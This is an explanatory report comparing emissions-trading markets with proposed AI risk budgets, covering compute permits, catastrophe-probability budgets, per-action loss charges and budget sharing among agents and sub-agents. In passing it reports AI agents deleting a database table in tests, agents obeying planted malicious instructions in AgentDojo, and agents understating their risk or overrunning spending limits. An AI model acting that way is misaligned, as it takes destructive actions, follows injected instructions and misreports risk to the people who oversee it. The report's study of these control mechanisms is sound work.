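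California's wholesale electricity market paid every generator the same price, set by the most expensive plant needed at that hour. The dirtiest plants in Los Angeles emitted more than five pounds of pollution per megawatt-hour. If such a plant set the price, a $1 rise in the price of a one-pound credit could justify adding $5 to the price of every megawatt-hour sold in much of the state. A company that also owned plants outside Los Angeles would collect the higher price on their output without needing credits for it.

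Suppose such a company overpays by $5 each for 12,000 credits, or $60,000 in total. If this raises the electricity price by $25 per megawatt-hour, the company earns that back in one hour by selling 2,400 megawatt-hours from its other plants.

Kolstad and Wolak examined 1,792 credit purchases. Generating companies with plants both inside and outside Los Angeles paid 21 to 27 percent more than other buyers for year-2000 credits, but the same as others for 1998 and 1999 credits. The spread of prices widened, and the average trade shrank from 134,000 credits in 1998 to 11,900 in 2001, as one would expect if some buyers wanted a high price on record more than they wanted credits. Kolstad and Wolak also estimated generators' costs from their bids. The estimates rose one for one with fuel costs but by less with credit costs, which suggests that generators didn't treat credits as a full cost.

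This is good evidence that some buyers overpaid, but it can't show why. Only two companies, Dynegy and Reliant, had plants on both sides of the boundary, and a generator that urgently needed credits might also buy small amounts at bad prices. A premium of about 25 percent is small compared with a ninefold rise, most of which probably came from real scarcity. The number of credits had been falling every year, and electricity imports dropped by half in 2000, so the Los Angeles plants had to run much more.

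The lack of banking made this worse. Until 1999 companies received more credits than they used, but the unused ones expired, so there was no reserve for 2000. In 2001 the regulator took large power plants out of the market and charged them a fixed fee of $7.50 for each pound they emitted beyond their credits. That ended any gain from bidding up credits, but it also stopped the cap from limiting the largest polluters' emissions.

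### Crimes and loose rules

| Abuse | Legal? | Did it raise emissions? | Possible without trading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra waste gas | Mostly | Yes, where credits exceeded real cuts | Only if a government pays for cuts |
| Credits for cuts that would have happened anyway | Mostly | Yes | Only if a government pays for cuts |
| Resource shuffling | Often | Yes, compared with what the cap promised | Yes |
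| Inflated baselines | Often | Yes | Yes |
| VAT fraud | No | No | No |
| Theft of allowances | No | No | No |
| Holding back allowances | Often | No | No |
| False emissions readings | No | Yes | Yes |

Except for false readings, the crimes took money from governments and companies but left the cap intact. Most of the damage to the cap came from people who followed the rules or came close to following them. Police and courts can do little about that, so the regulator has to write better rules and check how participants respond.

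Trading can also make hiding emissions more profitable. If a plant has a fixed limit and can't sell the unused part, its owner gains by hiding emissions only if the plant would otherwise exceed the limit. When allowances can be traded, every hidden ton leaves a spare allowance to sell, even at a plant that is well within its limit. Banking has a similar effect, because the owner can save the spare allowance and sell it when the price is higher.

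### Why cheating was rare in the Acid Rain Program

Careful measurement helps explain the Acid Rain Program's near-complete compliance. Operators had to test their continuous monitors regularly against a separate instrument. If a monitor broke down, EPA filled the gap with an estimate that became less favourable to the plant the more often data were missing, so operators gained nothing by switching off a monitor when emissions were high.

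The penalty for a shortfall was automatic, so EPA didn't have to prove intent or go to court, and the plant still owed the missing allowances. If an allowance costs $150 and the fine is $2,000, hiding a ton of emissions saves money on average only if the chance of getting caught is below 150 ÷ 2,150, or about 7 percent. Knowingly filing false data was also a crime.

The programme was also easier to protect from gaming than most, because it covered a few thousand large, fixed chimneys and one gas that instruments can measure directly. But it had the usual problem with baselines where Congress relied on them. Owners could volunteer extra generating units for Phase I and receive allowances based on the units' past emissions. Many of the units they chose had already reduced their emissions for other reasons, so this added spare allowances to the programme without any new cuts.

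## What an AI risk budget would count

The Acid Rain Program counted tons of a single gas, and instruments in the chimneys measured them. An AI risk budget has no obvious unit. Published proposals would count computing power, the probability of a catastrophe, or the loss an action might cause.

A ton of carbon dioxide works well as a unit because it is measurable, interchangeable with a ton emitted elsewhere, attributable to one holder (the plant's operator) and stable over time. Each proposed AI unit lacks at least one of these properties.

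### Permits for computing power

Compute is the amount of calculation a computer does, counted in arithmetic operations. Training a model takes a great deal of compute, and each use of the finished model, called inference, takes some additional compute.

Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article for the World Economic Forum, proposes tradable permits for training. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total compute available for them over some period. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, so that

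permits needed = compute used × risk multiplier

For a run that uses 100 units of compute, a developer with good safeguards and a multiplier of 0.5 would need 50 permits, and one with a multiplier of 2 would need 200. The multipliers resemble the weights a regulator could give to power plants upwind of a city. Christoph favours compute because cloud companies already meter and bill it, while regulating a model's capabilities requires subjective judgements. But setting the multiplier requires those judgements too. Without the multiplier, the permits would limit only compute, and Christoph accepts that "compute is not harm".

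Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose AI Allowances for inference only, because they think a cap on training would harm research. Each company would receive

A = O × B × C

where A is its allowances, O is the number of operations it performs, B is a benchmark for the power needed per operation, and C is an adjustment that the regulator can use to reward clean energy or punish earlier violations. If the company actually uses E units of power per operation, it can perform

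F = A ÷ E

operations. Suppose it performs 100 units of computing, and B and C are both 1. It gets 100 allowances. If it needs only 0.8 units of power per operation, they cover 125 units of computing, and it can sell or save whatever it doesn't use.

Bornstein and Bedi want this scheme to improve efficiency, reduce energy use and help universities and small companies compete with the largest developers. Letting an efficient company compute more suits those aims, but the scheme would work badly as a limit on risk, since every improvement in efficiency would let companies run more AI on the same allowances.

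It may not limit computing very firmly either. Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company uses less compute when allowances have a price. With one choice of values in their model, the company cuts its use from 10 units to 7.1. But the proof assumes the company's allocation is fixed, while their formula bases it on the company's own output. If extra computing this year brings extra allowances later, a company at the benchmark gets back most of what it paid. Grubb and Neuhoff warned of the same problem when European governments considered basing allocations on recent emissions.

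The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* (2026) is a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. A group of countries caps the growth of computing hardware and robots, and companies need permits for both. By 2032 the American caps are 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips, and a robot permit costs about $200,000. Rodriguez and Cox explain in a summary of the plan that proceeds from compute permits pay for a citizens' dividend at a time when few Americans still have jobs. The economists Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) also consider such permits, purely as a way to share out income, in their survey *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. The caps in *Plan A* slow everything that depends on the hardware, but a permit costs the same whether its owner uses the chip to design drugs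 or to build a more dangerous model.

A regulator could partly solve that problem by counting compute according to its use. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies disclose how they divide their compute, have the figures audited, and limit the share used for research on more capable models. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. However, a limit on the share doesn't cap the total, so a company that doubles its data centres can double the compute it uses for capabilities research and still comply.

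### How compute drifts as a unit

A fixed amount of compute achieves more each year because researchers find better ways to train models. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this algorithmic progress has contributed more to the recent growth in capabilities than extra compute has. Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. A regulator using the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold from a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, would have missed these models.

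Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure the drift. They put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, on which a model scores 50 percent on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. This let them compare models that had never taken the same tests. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. After n years, then,

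equivalent compute = actual compute × 6<sup>n</sup>

The table applies this rate to a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

| Years after the cap is set | Operations that would achieve as much with the original methods | Cap that would keep capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 1 | 6.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
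| 3 | 2.2 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

To keep up, the regulator would have to cut the cap by 83 percent a year, while the EU's carbon cap currently falls by 4.3 percent a year. The sixfold figure is uncertain, but even at a threefold rate, a developer could achieve 27 times as much with the same permit after three years. The regulator could adjust the cap as methods improve, but developers usually know about new methods first.

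Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a cap would probably slow progress even as developers got more capability from each permit. But that change in capability per permit makes compute a poor measure of how much risk developers have taken over several years.

Another option is to limit capability directly. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss already reflects better algorithms, but Kaplan points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve problems. Loss is also a level, like a temperature. It could trigger a safety requirement, but it couldn't be the unit of a budget because a company can't use up part of it or sell what is left.

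### Budgets in the probability of catastrophe

The forum post *Risk Contracts* proposes counting the harm itself. Each holder would start with a permitted chance of destroying the world, such as 5 in a trillion, and subtract the estimated chance that each of its actions would do so. Anyone who built an intelligent machine would have to give it part of their budget. In the comments, the author suggests giving every person alive in 2016 a chance of 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>. With about 7.4 billion people, the total would be roughly 1 in 135,000.

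In theory, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction is an excellent unit. It is equally bad whoever causes it, so one holder's risk can replace another's, and it means the same in 2040 as it does now. But nobody can measure it. A budget also may not be able to simply add up these probabilities, because AI agents often run the same model and may fail for the same reasons.

### When probabilities can be added

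For two actions,

chance of at least one harm = chance from A + chance from B − chance of both

The last term can't be negative, so the chance of at least one harm is never more than the sum. Suppose action A has a 3 percent chance of causing harm and action B a 2 percent chance. The sum is 5 percent. If the two harms can't both happen, the chance of at least one is exactly 5 percent. If they are independent, it is 4.94 percent, and if B causes harm only when A does, it is 3 percent. The same limit holds for any number of actions. A ledger that adds up probabilities therefore never understates the chance of at least one harm, whether or not the harms are correlated.

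Subtracting each action's risk from the budget can overstate the total risk. One commenter on *Risk Contracts* gave the example of seven rounds of Russian roulette with a six-chambered revolver. Subtracting one-sixth for each round uses up seven-sixths of a life, although the player has only a 72 percent chance of dying. (The commenter also argued that surviving a round should restore the budget, which is a separate question about time.) The author correctly replied that the difference hardly matters when probabilities are small. If the risks of many independent actions add up to 1 percent, the chance of at least one harm is about 0.995 percent.

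The sum also equals the average number of harms, however they are correlated, but it doesn't show how many could happen at once. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, so the sum is 1 percent. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one harm is about 1 percent, and the chance of several is very small. If a shared trigger makes them all fail together, the chance of any harm is only 0.01 percent, but all 100 harms would happen at once. A regulator who is especially worried about simultaneous failures needs a separate limit for them.

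The sum of the charges is a safe limit only if each charge also reflects what other agents have already done. If one agent deletes a database and another then deletes its only backup, neither deletion would have done lasting harm alone, so a checker that assessed each in isolation might charge nothing for either.

### Charging for the possible loss

Adding probabilities treats all harms alike, so it suits a budget for one narrowly defined disaster. But most agents can do damage of very different sizes. In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen (2026) proposes the Actuarial Action Interface, a system that charges each action for the loss it might cause, as an insurer would.

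When an agent proposes an action, the system compares it with a safe default that the contract fixed beforehand. For deleting a database table, the default is to record the proposal without deleting anything. The charge is

charge = estimated risk of the action − estimated risk of the safe default + a safety margin

If the charge fits within the remaining reserve, the system deducts it and gives the agent's software a token that allows this one action and becomes invalid if the situation changes first. If the charge doesn't fit, the system carries out the safe default or asks a human. The operator can't choose the default after seeing the charge, so it can't pick one that makes the charge look low.

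Every action belongs to one of seven classes:

| Class | Example | Safe default | Charged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | View an order | The action itself | No |
| Additive write | Add a line to a log | The action itself | No |
| Small payment | Issue a coupon below the cap | The action itself | No |
| Modifying write | Change a customer's address | Show the change without making it | Yes |
| Destructive | Delete a database table | Record the proposal | Yes |
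| Large payment | Pay a refund above the cap | Draft it for human approval | Yes |
| External commitment | Email a customer | Pass it to a human | Yes |

An action that fits several classes goes into the first that applies in a fixed order: external commitments, then payments, then changes to data. A bank transfer that also commits the company to a supplier counts as an external commitment, because the company can't undo it alone. A payment below the cap counts as a small payment and uses none of the budget, even if it also deletes data. Reading data also uses none of this budget, but it can reveal private information, so Chen keeps a separate budget for reads.

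Chen tested the system in four settings and calculated the reserve needed before agents could use half of their authority, with more serious actions usually counting for more. The reserve was 289 units for a simulated refund desk, 576 for retail customer service records, 1,014 for airline customer service records, and 6,457 for a database. The largest figure is 22 times the smallest, or more than 27 times if the database figure is above 8,000, as Chen says elsewhere in the paper.

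The spread mostly reflects the worst action available in each setting. Deleting one database table required about 6,400 units, while a cap limited the size of refunds. A reserve of 1,000 units therefore allowed every action at the refund desk and none of the charged actions in the database, so giving every agent the same budget would make little sense. The figures depend on the losses Chen assigned to each mistake, so they don't show how dangerous databases and refund desks are.

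In the database test, agents also often took the worst action when the reserve was just large enough to cover it. With 6,250 units, they never deleted the table and the average loss was $227. With 6,500, they deleted it in 53 percent of runs and the average loss rose to $947, not far below the roughly $1,075 lost with no controls. A budget limits how often agents can take a costly action, but if even one such action is unacceptable, the designer has to forbid it separately.

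### Why high percentiles don't add

A cautious designer will want to count more than an action's average loss against the budget, because the average doesn't show how bad rare outcomes could be. A common choice is a high percentile, such as the 95th, which is the loss that an action stays at or below 95 percent of the time. But adding percentiles across actions, unlike adding probabilities, can greatly understate their combined risk.

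Suppose an agent takes ten independent actions, and each has a 4 percent chance of losing $1 million and otherwise loses nothing. The table compares four ways of charging for them.

| Charge | For each action | Sum of ten charges | Correct figure for all ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss | 4 percent | 40 percent | 34 percent |
| Average loss | $40,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| 95th percentile | $0 | $0 | $2 million |
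| Average of the worst 5 percent of outcomes | $800,000 | $8 million | $2.1 million |

In the third row, the ledger shows no risk because each action has a 96 percent chance of losing nothing. Yet there is about a 6 percent chance that at least two of the ten actions go wrong. Adding up the charges in the last row, which insurers call expected shortfall, never understates the total risk, but here the sum is almost four times too high.

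Adding up percentiles can also overstate the total when losses are frequent and independent, because small losses partly offset large ones. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (*The Irreversibility Budget*, 2026) charge AI agents' purchases at the 95th percentile of loss and warn that a shared trigger can make the real total exceed what independent charges would cover.

Chen avoids the problem by using a stricter percentile for each action. The addition rule limits the chance that any reserve is too low to the sum of the individual chances, and if none is too low, the total reserve covers the total loss. For 1,000 actions and a 5 percent chance of failure overall, each reserve has to be high enough 99.995 percent of the time. Losses above that level occur only once in 20,000 cases, so a company would need a very long record to estimate it. In the example with ten actions, each reserve would have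 to be high enough 99.5 percent of the time. Each action would then require a reserve of $1 million, and the agent would need $10 million to cover a total loss whose 95th percentile is $2 million.

Correlation matters for another kind of charge too. In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), Chen mainly uses a formula that gives extra weight to large losses:

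risk = ln(average of e<sup>γ × loss</sup>) ÷ γ

A larger γ means more caution. If an action has a 1 percent chance of losing $10,000 and γ is 0.0005 per dollar, the average loss is $100, but the formula gives a risk of $1,812. Two such actions that are independent have a combined risk of exactly twice that, $3,624. If both always fail together, their combined risk is $10,799, so the first action should be charged $1,812 and the second $8,987. Chen's method allows for this by calculating each charge in light of earlier actions, but the calculation has to include the connection between the two actions.

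The same care applies when a budget covers the parts of one system. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for monitoring AI risk, sets separate limits for data, hardware and models and adds them to get the total. This is safe if the limits are probabilities of failure, even when one flaw affects two parts, but it may understate the total risk if they are 95th percentiles of loss.

### How the units compare with a ton

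| Unit | Measurable | Interchangeable | Attributable to one holder | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ton of carbon dioxide | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compute | Yes, with access to the data centre | No, because harm depends on its use | Usually | No |
| Probability of catastrophe | No | Yes | Only by a legal rule | Yes, but estimates change |
| Loss per action | Partly, for common losses | Within similar settings | Only by a legal rule | Only with regular recalibration |

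Compute is the easiest of the three to measure, though less clearly so for outsiders. Kaplan says public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. A regulator would need meters, audits or verified reports like those Larsen and Dean propose.

It is often unclear who should be charged for a risk. The web guide *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation* asks whether an AI system's risk belongs to its developer, the company deploying it, its user, or the suppliers of its data and infrastructure. Charging each of them in full would count the same risk several times. A coal mine, a power station and the station's customers all contribute to a ton of carbon dioxide, and emissions regulators chose to make the power station responsible. A law could likewise make whoever operates an AI agent responsible for its risk. This would be harder for a model that anyone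 can download and run, because the regulator may not know who the operators are.

Chen's theory assumes that someone can observe each agent's total exposure, assign it to a holder and update it before the next action. That seems realistic within one company's payment system. Many companies would need a shared registry, as emissions markets have, but with entries arriving fractions of a second apart instead of once a year.

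Estimates of loss also go out of date when the model changes. In a small live test, Chen gave three models a reserve large enough to let them delete a table that was still in use. Two models deleted it in all five runs, and the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, deleted it in two of five. A company that switches models may therefore face a different risk under the same budget.

### Is an imperfect unit better than none?

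Christoph defends compute permits on the grounds that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all". Banks already have to hold capital according to rough estimates of how risky their loans are, and carbon markets became useful despite early mistakes. *Risk Contracts* argues similarly that a budget needs only a reasonably certain upper bound on the probability of a catastrophe, not the exact value. Rocket engineers use failure rates to decide how many spare components to install, and AI developers could decide in the same way how many safeguards to build.

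Commenters on the post replied that carbon dioxide is easy to measure, but a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying the world is not. Statistics support them. If an action has caused no harm in n independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that its chance of causing harm is below about 3/n. Showing that the chance is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 harmless trials, and showing that it is below 1 in a trillion takes about 3 trillion. Nobody can run even one such trial when the possible harm is the end of the world.

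Engineers avoid this by testing parts separately and combining the results, but the combined result depends on assumptions. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, both fail once in a million uses. If instead one failure in 20 comes from a shared flaw, both fail about once in 20,000 uses, 50 times as often.

The analysis may also be wrong in a way nobody has thought of. Suppose a developer calculates a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation misses something important, in which case the true chance is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about one in a million, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. One commenter cited Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed although its models showed little risk, and argued that people who trust a risk model often take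 more of the risks it leaves out.

The defence is much stronger for losses that happen often. A company can compare what it charged for refunds with what it actually lost, and correct the charges every month. There is no such record for catastrophes, so an error in the charges could go unnoticed until it was too late to correct. Compute permits can also be useful, as long as the regulator treats them as a way to slow development and keeps lowering the cap.

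A ton of sulphur dioxide was a poor measure of harm, but the American cap on tons still prevented a great many deaths. Credits for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas, also used a rough measure, but they paid factories to produce more of it. The sulphur cap worked because every ton it removed did some good. An AI risk budget would likewise need a unit that reliably makes serious harm less likely when developers use less of it. Compute probably meets this requirement to some extent. A calculated probability of catastrophe may not, because a developer can lower the figure by changing the calculation without changing the system.

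## Sharing or transferring a risk budget between AI agents

A company that runs several AI agents under one risk budget can share it among them in three ways. It can give each agent a fixed share, which lapses if the agent doesn't use it. It can deduct every agent's charges from one shared pool. Or it can give out shares that agents may sell to each other or pass on to agents working for them.

Suppose the budget is 100 units a day, Agent A's work would use 80, and Agent B's would use 20.

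| Arrangement | A uses | B uses | Total | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares of 50 | 50 | 20 | 70 | 30 units lapse while A's work waits |
| Pool | 80 | 20 | 100 | If A finds more work, it can use B's 20 first |
| Transferable shares of 50 | 80 | 20 | 100 | B may sell to an agent whose charges are too low |

Transfers let A do 30 more units of work with budget that B didn't need. If A has to pay for it, the budget also tends to go to whichever agent can earn the most with it. But the total risk rises from 70 units to 100, just as emissions rise when a power plant sells an allowance that it would have let expire. The company could instead use part of the gain to reduce risk, by setting a smaller total budget. A budget of 70 with transferable shares would allow the same work as a budget of 100 with fixed shares.

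### Moving risk between robots

The most direct test of moving risk between agents comes from robotics. In *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation*, Parimi and Williams (2025) planned routes for teams of five or ten simulated robots that had to reach separate goals without colliding. A route's risk score was higher the closer it passed to obstacles, and the team's total score had to stay within a limit. When each robot had a fixed, equal share of that limit, the planner never succeeded at any limit they tried, because some robots needed more than their share.

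Two methods of moving the shares did much better. One took spare risk from robots with easy routes and gave it to robots that were stuck. The other put a price on risk and had each robot choose the route with the lowest value of

length + price × risk

The planner raised the price when the team's total risk was over the limit and lowered it when the total was under. Both methods succeeded nearly every time except at the tightest limits, where the success rate of the method without prices fell to about 75 percent. The method with prices also found shorter routes when the limit was looser.

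This idea appears earlier in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014), which divides a total limit on the probability of failure into individual limits and treats them like any other scarce resource. In the robot experiments, one planner estimated every robot's risk with the same model, and no robot gained by getting a bigger share. These experiments show that moving risk to where it is needed can be very useful, but they don't show that separate owners would report their risks honestly.

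### Fifty purchasing agents with one budget

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line. The company would tolerate losses of up to $250,000 in a trading day. In most of a run's 1,000 time steps, each agent had a 0.05 percent chance of proposing a purchase, but a supplier's price spike raised this to 5 percent for 50 steps. On average, the agents would propose about 24 purchases outside the spike and 125 during it. A typical purchase cost $15,000, of which the company could recover 75 percent on average.

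In one version, software checked each purchase separately, capping it at $50,000 and limiting how often each agent could buy. In the other, the software also deducted a charge from a shared budget of $250,000 before each purchase, and refused the purchase if the charge exceeded what was left. The charge was 52 percent of the price, the 95th percentile of loss.

With separate checks, losses exceeded the limit in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times the limit (about $600,000), although every purchase had passed its check. With the shared budget, losses never exceeded the limit. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler then added agents but kept the limit at $250,000. With separate checks, losses reached 9.7 times the limit at 200 agents and 48 times (about $12 million) at 1,000. The increase follows almost directly from the set-up, since 20 times as many agents make about 20 times as many purchases. With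 the shared budget, losses stayed near 48 percent of the limit however many agents there were, because the charge was about twice the average loss.

The shared budget allowed all the routine purchases before the spike but only 14 percent of those during it. A budget of twice the limit allowed more, but losses then exceeded the limit in up to a third of runs.

Equal fixed shares would have been far more restrictive. Each agent would have had $5,000, while the charge for a typical purchase was $7,800. At least half of all purchases would therefore have been impossible, even on a day when most of the budget was unused.

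The software also has to deduct the charge before the purchase. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tried a circuit breaker that stopped all the agents once observed losses reached the limit. Losses ended up 3 percent over the limit when the breaker detected them instantly, and 2.2 times the limit when it detected them 50 steps late. Deducting first can be fast. Reserving and confirming a charge took about 2.6 millionths of a second on one computer, though a permanent record shared by many computers would take longer.

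One group of agents can use up a pooled budget for everyone. To test this, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler added a rogue workflow (a group of agents working on one job) that kept drawing on the pool. Another workflow then completed only 48 percent of its work. When they also limited each workflow to a nested sub-budget of 60 percent of the total, this rose to 89 percent, and the company's overall limit still held. Such a ceiling keeps most of the pool's flexibility, because a workflow can still use more than an equal share when others use less.

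No agent in the study could sell its share or pass it to another agent, so the results support a shared balance with sub-budgets but provide little evidence about how a market would work.

### When one event affects every agent

The shared budget failed when the event that made agents buy also made their purchases harder to undo. For example, if 50 agents order the same part during a shortage and the price then collapses, the company can't resell the parts for much, so every order loses more than expected.

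Mohammadi and Bindschaedler reduced the average recovery during the spike from 75 percent of the price to 25 percent. Losses then exceeded the limit in 59 percent of runs, although the ledger still showed the company within its budget. The charge to the budget was 52 percent of the price, but the average loss was now 75 percent. If the agents spent the whole budget on such purchases, the company would lose about $360,000 on average.

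Raising the charges during the spike helped only if the software detected the change almost immediately. With a five-step delay, losses exceeded the limit in 39 percent of runs, and a ten-step delay was no better than never detecting the change.

Transferable shares could make this worse than fixed shares would. Agents affected by the event would be eager to buy budget, and unaffected agents would have some to spare, so more of the budget would go to purchases that fail together.

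Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 records of AI agents taking two public tests to find out whether real agents respond alike. In 165 tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the kind of outside action an agent took, such as a payment or a deletion, depended much more on the task than on the agent. The other test, AgentDojo, plants malicious instructions in material that agents read. Among agents that met the same planted instruction while working on different tasks, an average of 84 percent took the same kind of outside action. The figure was 48 percent for the instruction with the least agreement.

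This is good evidence that a shared trigger can make many agents act alike, though the broad categories of action probably raised the agreement. The agents also took the tests separately, with no real losses, so the records don't show how often losses rise together.

### Passing budget to sub-agents

An AI agent with a large task often starts other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of it. If it passes on part of its risk budget too, the software has to enforce this rule at every agent:

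own charges + budget passed to sub-agents ≤ budget received

*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) proves that total charges then never exceed the original budget, however many levels of sub-agents there are. The budget also limits the chance of at least one harm, even if the sub-agents' failures are connected, because the sum of the probabilities of each harm is never less than that chance. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) applies the same rule to resources such as computing time.

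Without such a rule, delegation can multiply risk. In a simple model, Wang assumes that each agent allowed to act has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If each agent gives the same permission to an average of 0.6 sub-agents, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1.2 percent. That chance rises to 9.7 percent with an average of one sub-agent and to 52 percent with an average of 1.4. Making every agent 500 times safer only reduces the 52 percent to 51 percent, because in the model the chain of sub-agents can go on forever. Real chains end, so these figures are only an illustration.

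Wang recommends charging a sub-agent against the risk budget when it is about to act, not when it is created. Suppose the budget is a 5 percent chance of harm and each sub-agent is charged 1 percent. Charging at creation would limit the parent agent to five sub-agents, while charging just before action lets it compare many proposals and deduct 1 percent only for the one it chooses. In a simulation, charging before action improved results by about 6 percent after accounting for the extra computation. This method is safe only if the sub-agents can't cause the harm in question while they prepare their proposals.

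The parent's choice of proposal can also make the charge wrong. In another of Wang's examples, half the proposals are harmless and half have a 2 percent chance of causing harm, so a charge of 1 percent is right on average. If the parent tends to pick the dangerous ones, perhaps because their expected benefits are larger, the true risk can be up to twice the charge. The charge has to account for why the parent chose that proposal.

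Software can break the basic rule by accident. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed cases of AI agents overrunning their spending budgets. In 11 incidents in the catalogue, sub-agents running at the same time spent from the same balance. If three sub-agents each see the same $10 balance and spend $8, they spend $24 in total. In Khan's tests, agents with an unprotected balance overspent in all 30 runs, and agents with a properly locked one never did. *Concordat* (2026), which describes software for running AI agents, reports that an early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with 100 units could pass −50 to a sub-agent and end up with 150.

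Refunds can also let agents spend the same budget twice. In an example from Zhu and Wang's *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026), a company authorises two payments and lets two sub-agents make one each. The first pays. The second sends its payment but gets no reply, so the software treats the payment as failed and refunds that share, which the first sub-agent then spends. When the missing payment goes through, the sub-agents have made three payments. To prevent this, the software must keep an uncertain action charged to the budget until it has proof that the action didn't happen.

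Zhu and Wang also prove that agents can't all safely draw on one pool while they are out of contact, because two of them could both spend the last unit. Agents that have to work while disconnected need to be given separate shares in advance.

Delegation can also make it unclear who is responsible. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn that each agent in a long chain may pass on a request without asking whether it makes sense. The company at the top of the chain may be unable to monitor agents several steps below. If the law holds the operator of the acting agent responsible, as emissions rules do with the operator of a power plant, a seller of risk budget has little reason to care how careful the buyer is.

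### When the least careful agent buys

The guide *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation* suggests that organisations with strong safety practices could sell spare risk budget to others that want to use more capable AI. Such a sale keeps total risk within the budget if the risk counted against each organisation's budget is accurate. Otherwise, it may move budget from a careful organisation to a careless one.

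Insurers have a similar problem, called adverse selection. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) gives the example of two companies whose AI voice agents handle financial advice. The agents look alike, but only one has good filters and human oversight. If an insurer charges both companies the same premium, the careful one may decide it is overpaying and leave, while the risky one stays.

Suppose two agents each declare a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm per action. The careful agent's figure is correct, but the other's true risk is ten times higher. They share a declared budget of 1 in 1,000, enough for 1,000 actions. If they split it evenly, each takes 500 actions and the true risk is

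500 × 0.000001 + 500 × 0.00001 = 0.0055

or about 0.55 percent. That is already over five times the intended 0.1 percent. If the riskier agent buys the whole budget, the true risk is about 1 percent.

The riskier agent may well be the buyer. Suppose each action earns $10, and the careful agent spends $4 on checks while the other spends $1. The right to take one more action is worth $6 to the careful agent and $9 to the riskier one, so they can agree on any price in between. If the careful agent earned more from each action because customers trusted it, it might buy the whole budget instead, and the true risk would fall to 0.1 percent. But whenever safety checks cost money and don't reduce the charge, skipping them gives an agent an advantage in bidding.

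### When a transfer preserves the limit

Let k be an agent's true risk divided by its declared risk. If one agent transfers a budget of b to another, and both would have used it in full, the true risk changes by

b × (buyer's k − seller's k)

In the example, b is 0.0005, the buyer's k is 10 and the seller's is 1, so the true risk rises by 0.45 percentage points. A transfer leaves the true risk unchanged if both agents understate their risk equally, but the intended limit is sure to hold only if no agent understates its risk. The charges must also allow for what other agents have done and for events that affect many agents at once. The software must remove the budget from the seller at the same time as it gives it to the buyer, and the seller must not need that budget for an action whose outcome is still unknown.

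The table shows how some safeguards would work in the example if the riskier agent buys as much as it can.

| Rule | Careful agent's actions | Riskier agent's actions | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfers | 500 | 500 | 0.55 percent |
| Unlimited transfers | 0 | 1,000 | 1.00 percent |
| No agent may hold more than 60 percent | 400 | 600 | 0.64 percent |
| Riskier agent receives one unit for every ten it buys | 0 | 550 | 0.55 percent |
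| Riskier agent pays ten times the charge for all its actions | 0 | 100 | 0.10 percent |

A ten-to-one trading ratio stops the transfer from adding risk, but it doesn't correct the riskier agent's original share. To correct it, the system would have to deduct ten times as much from that agent's budget for everything the agent does.

The regulator or company still has to find out which agent is riskier. *From Task Allocation to Risk Clearing* (Vassiliades, 2026) proposes a clearinghouse that assigns tasks to people, robots and software agents. It would compare each agent's predictions with what happened and demand larger safety margins from those that had been overconfident. The idea is untested, but it could work for common losses such as mistaken refunds. It would fail in the example, because after 500 actions each, the chance that neither agent has caused any harm is over 99 percent. An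 agent would have to complete about 300,000 actions without harm before we could be reasonably confident that its risk per action is below even 1 in 100,000. For rare harms, the ratio would have to depend mainly on inspections of each agent's safeguards, which are less reliable than records of outcomes.

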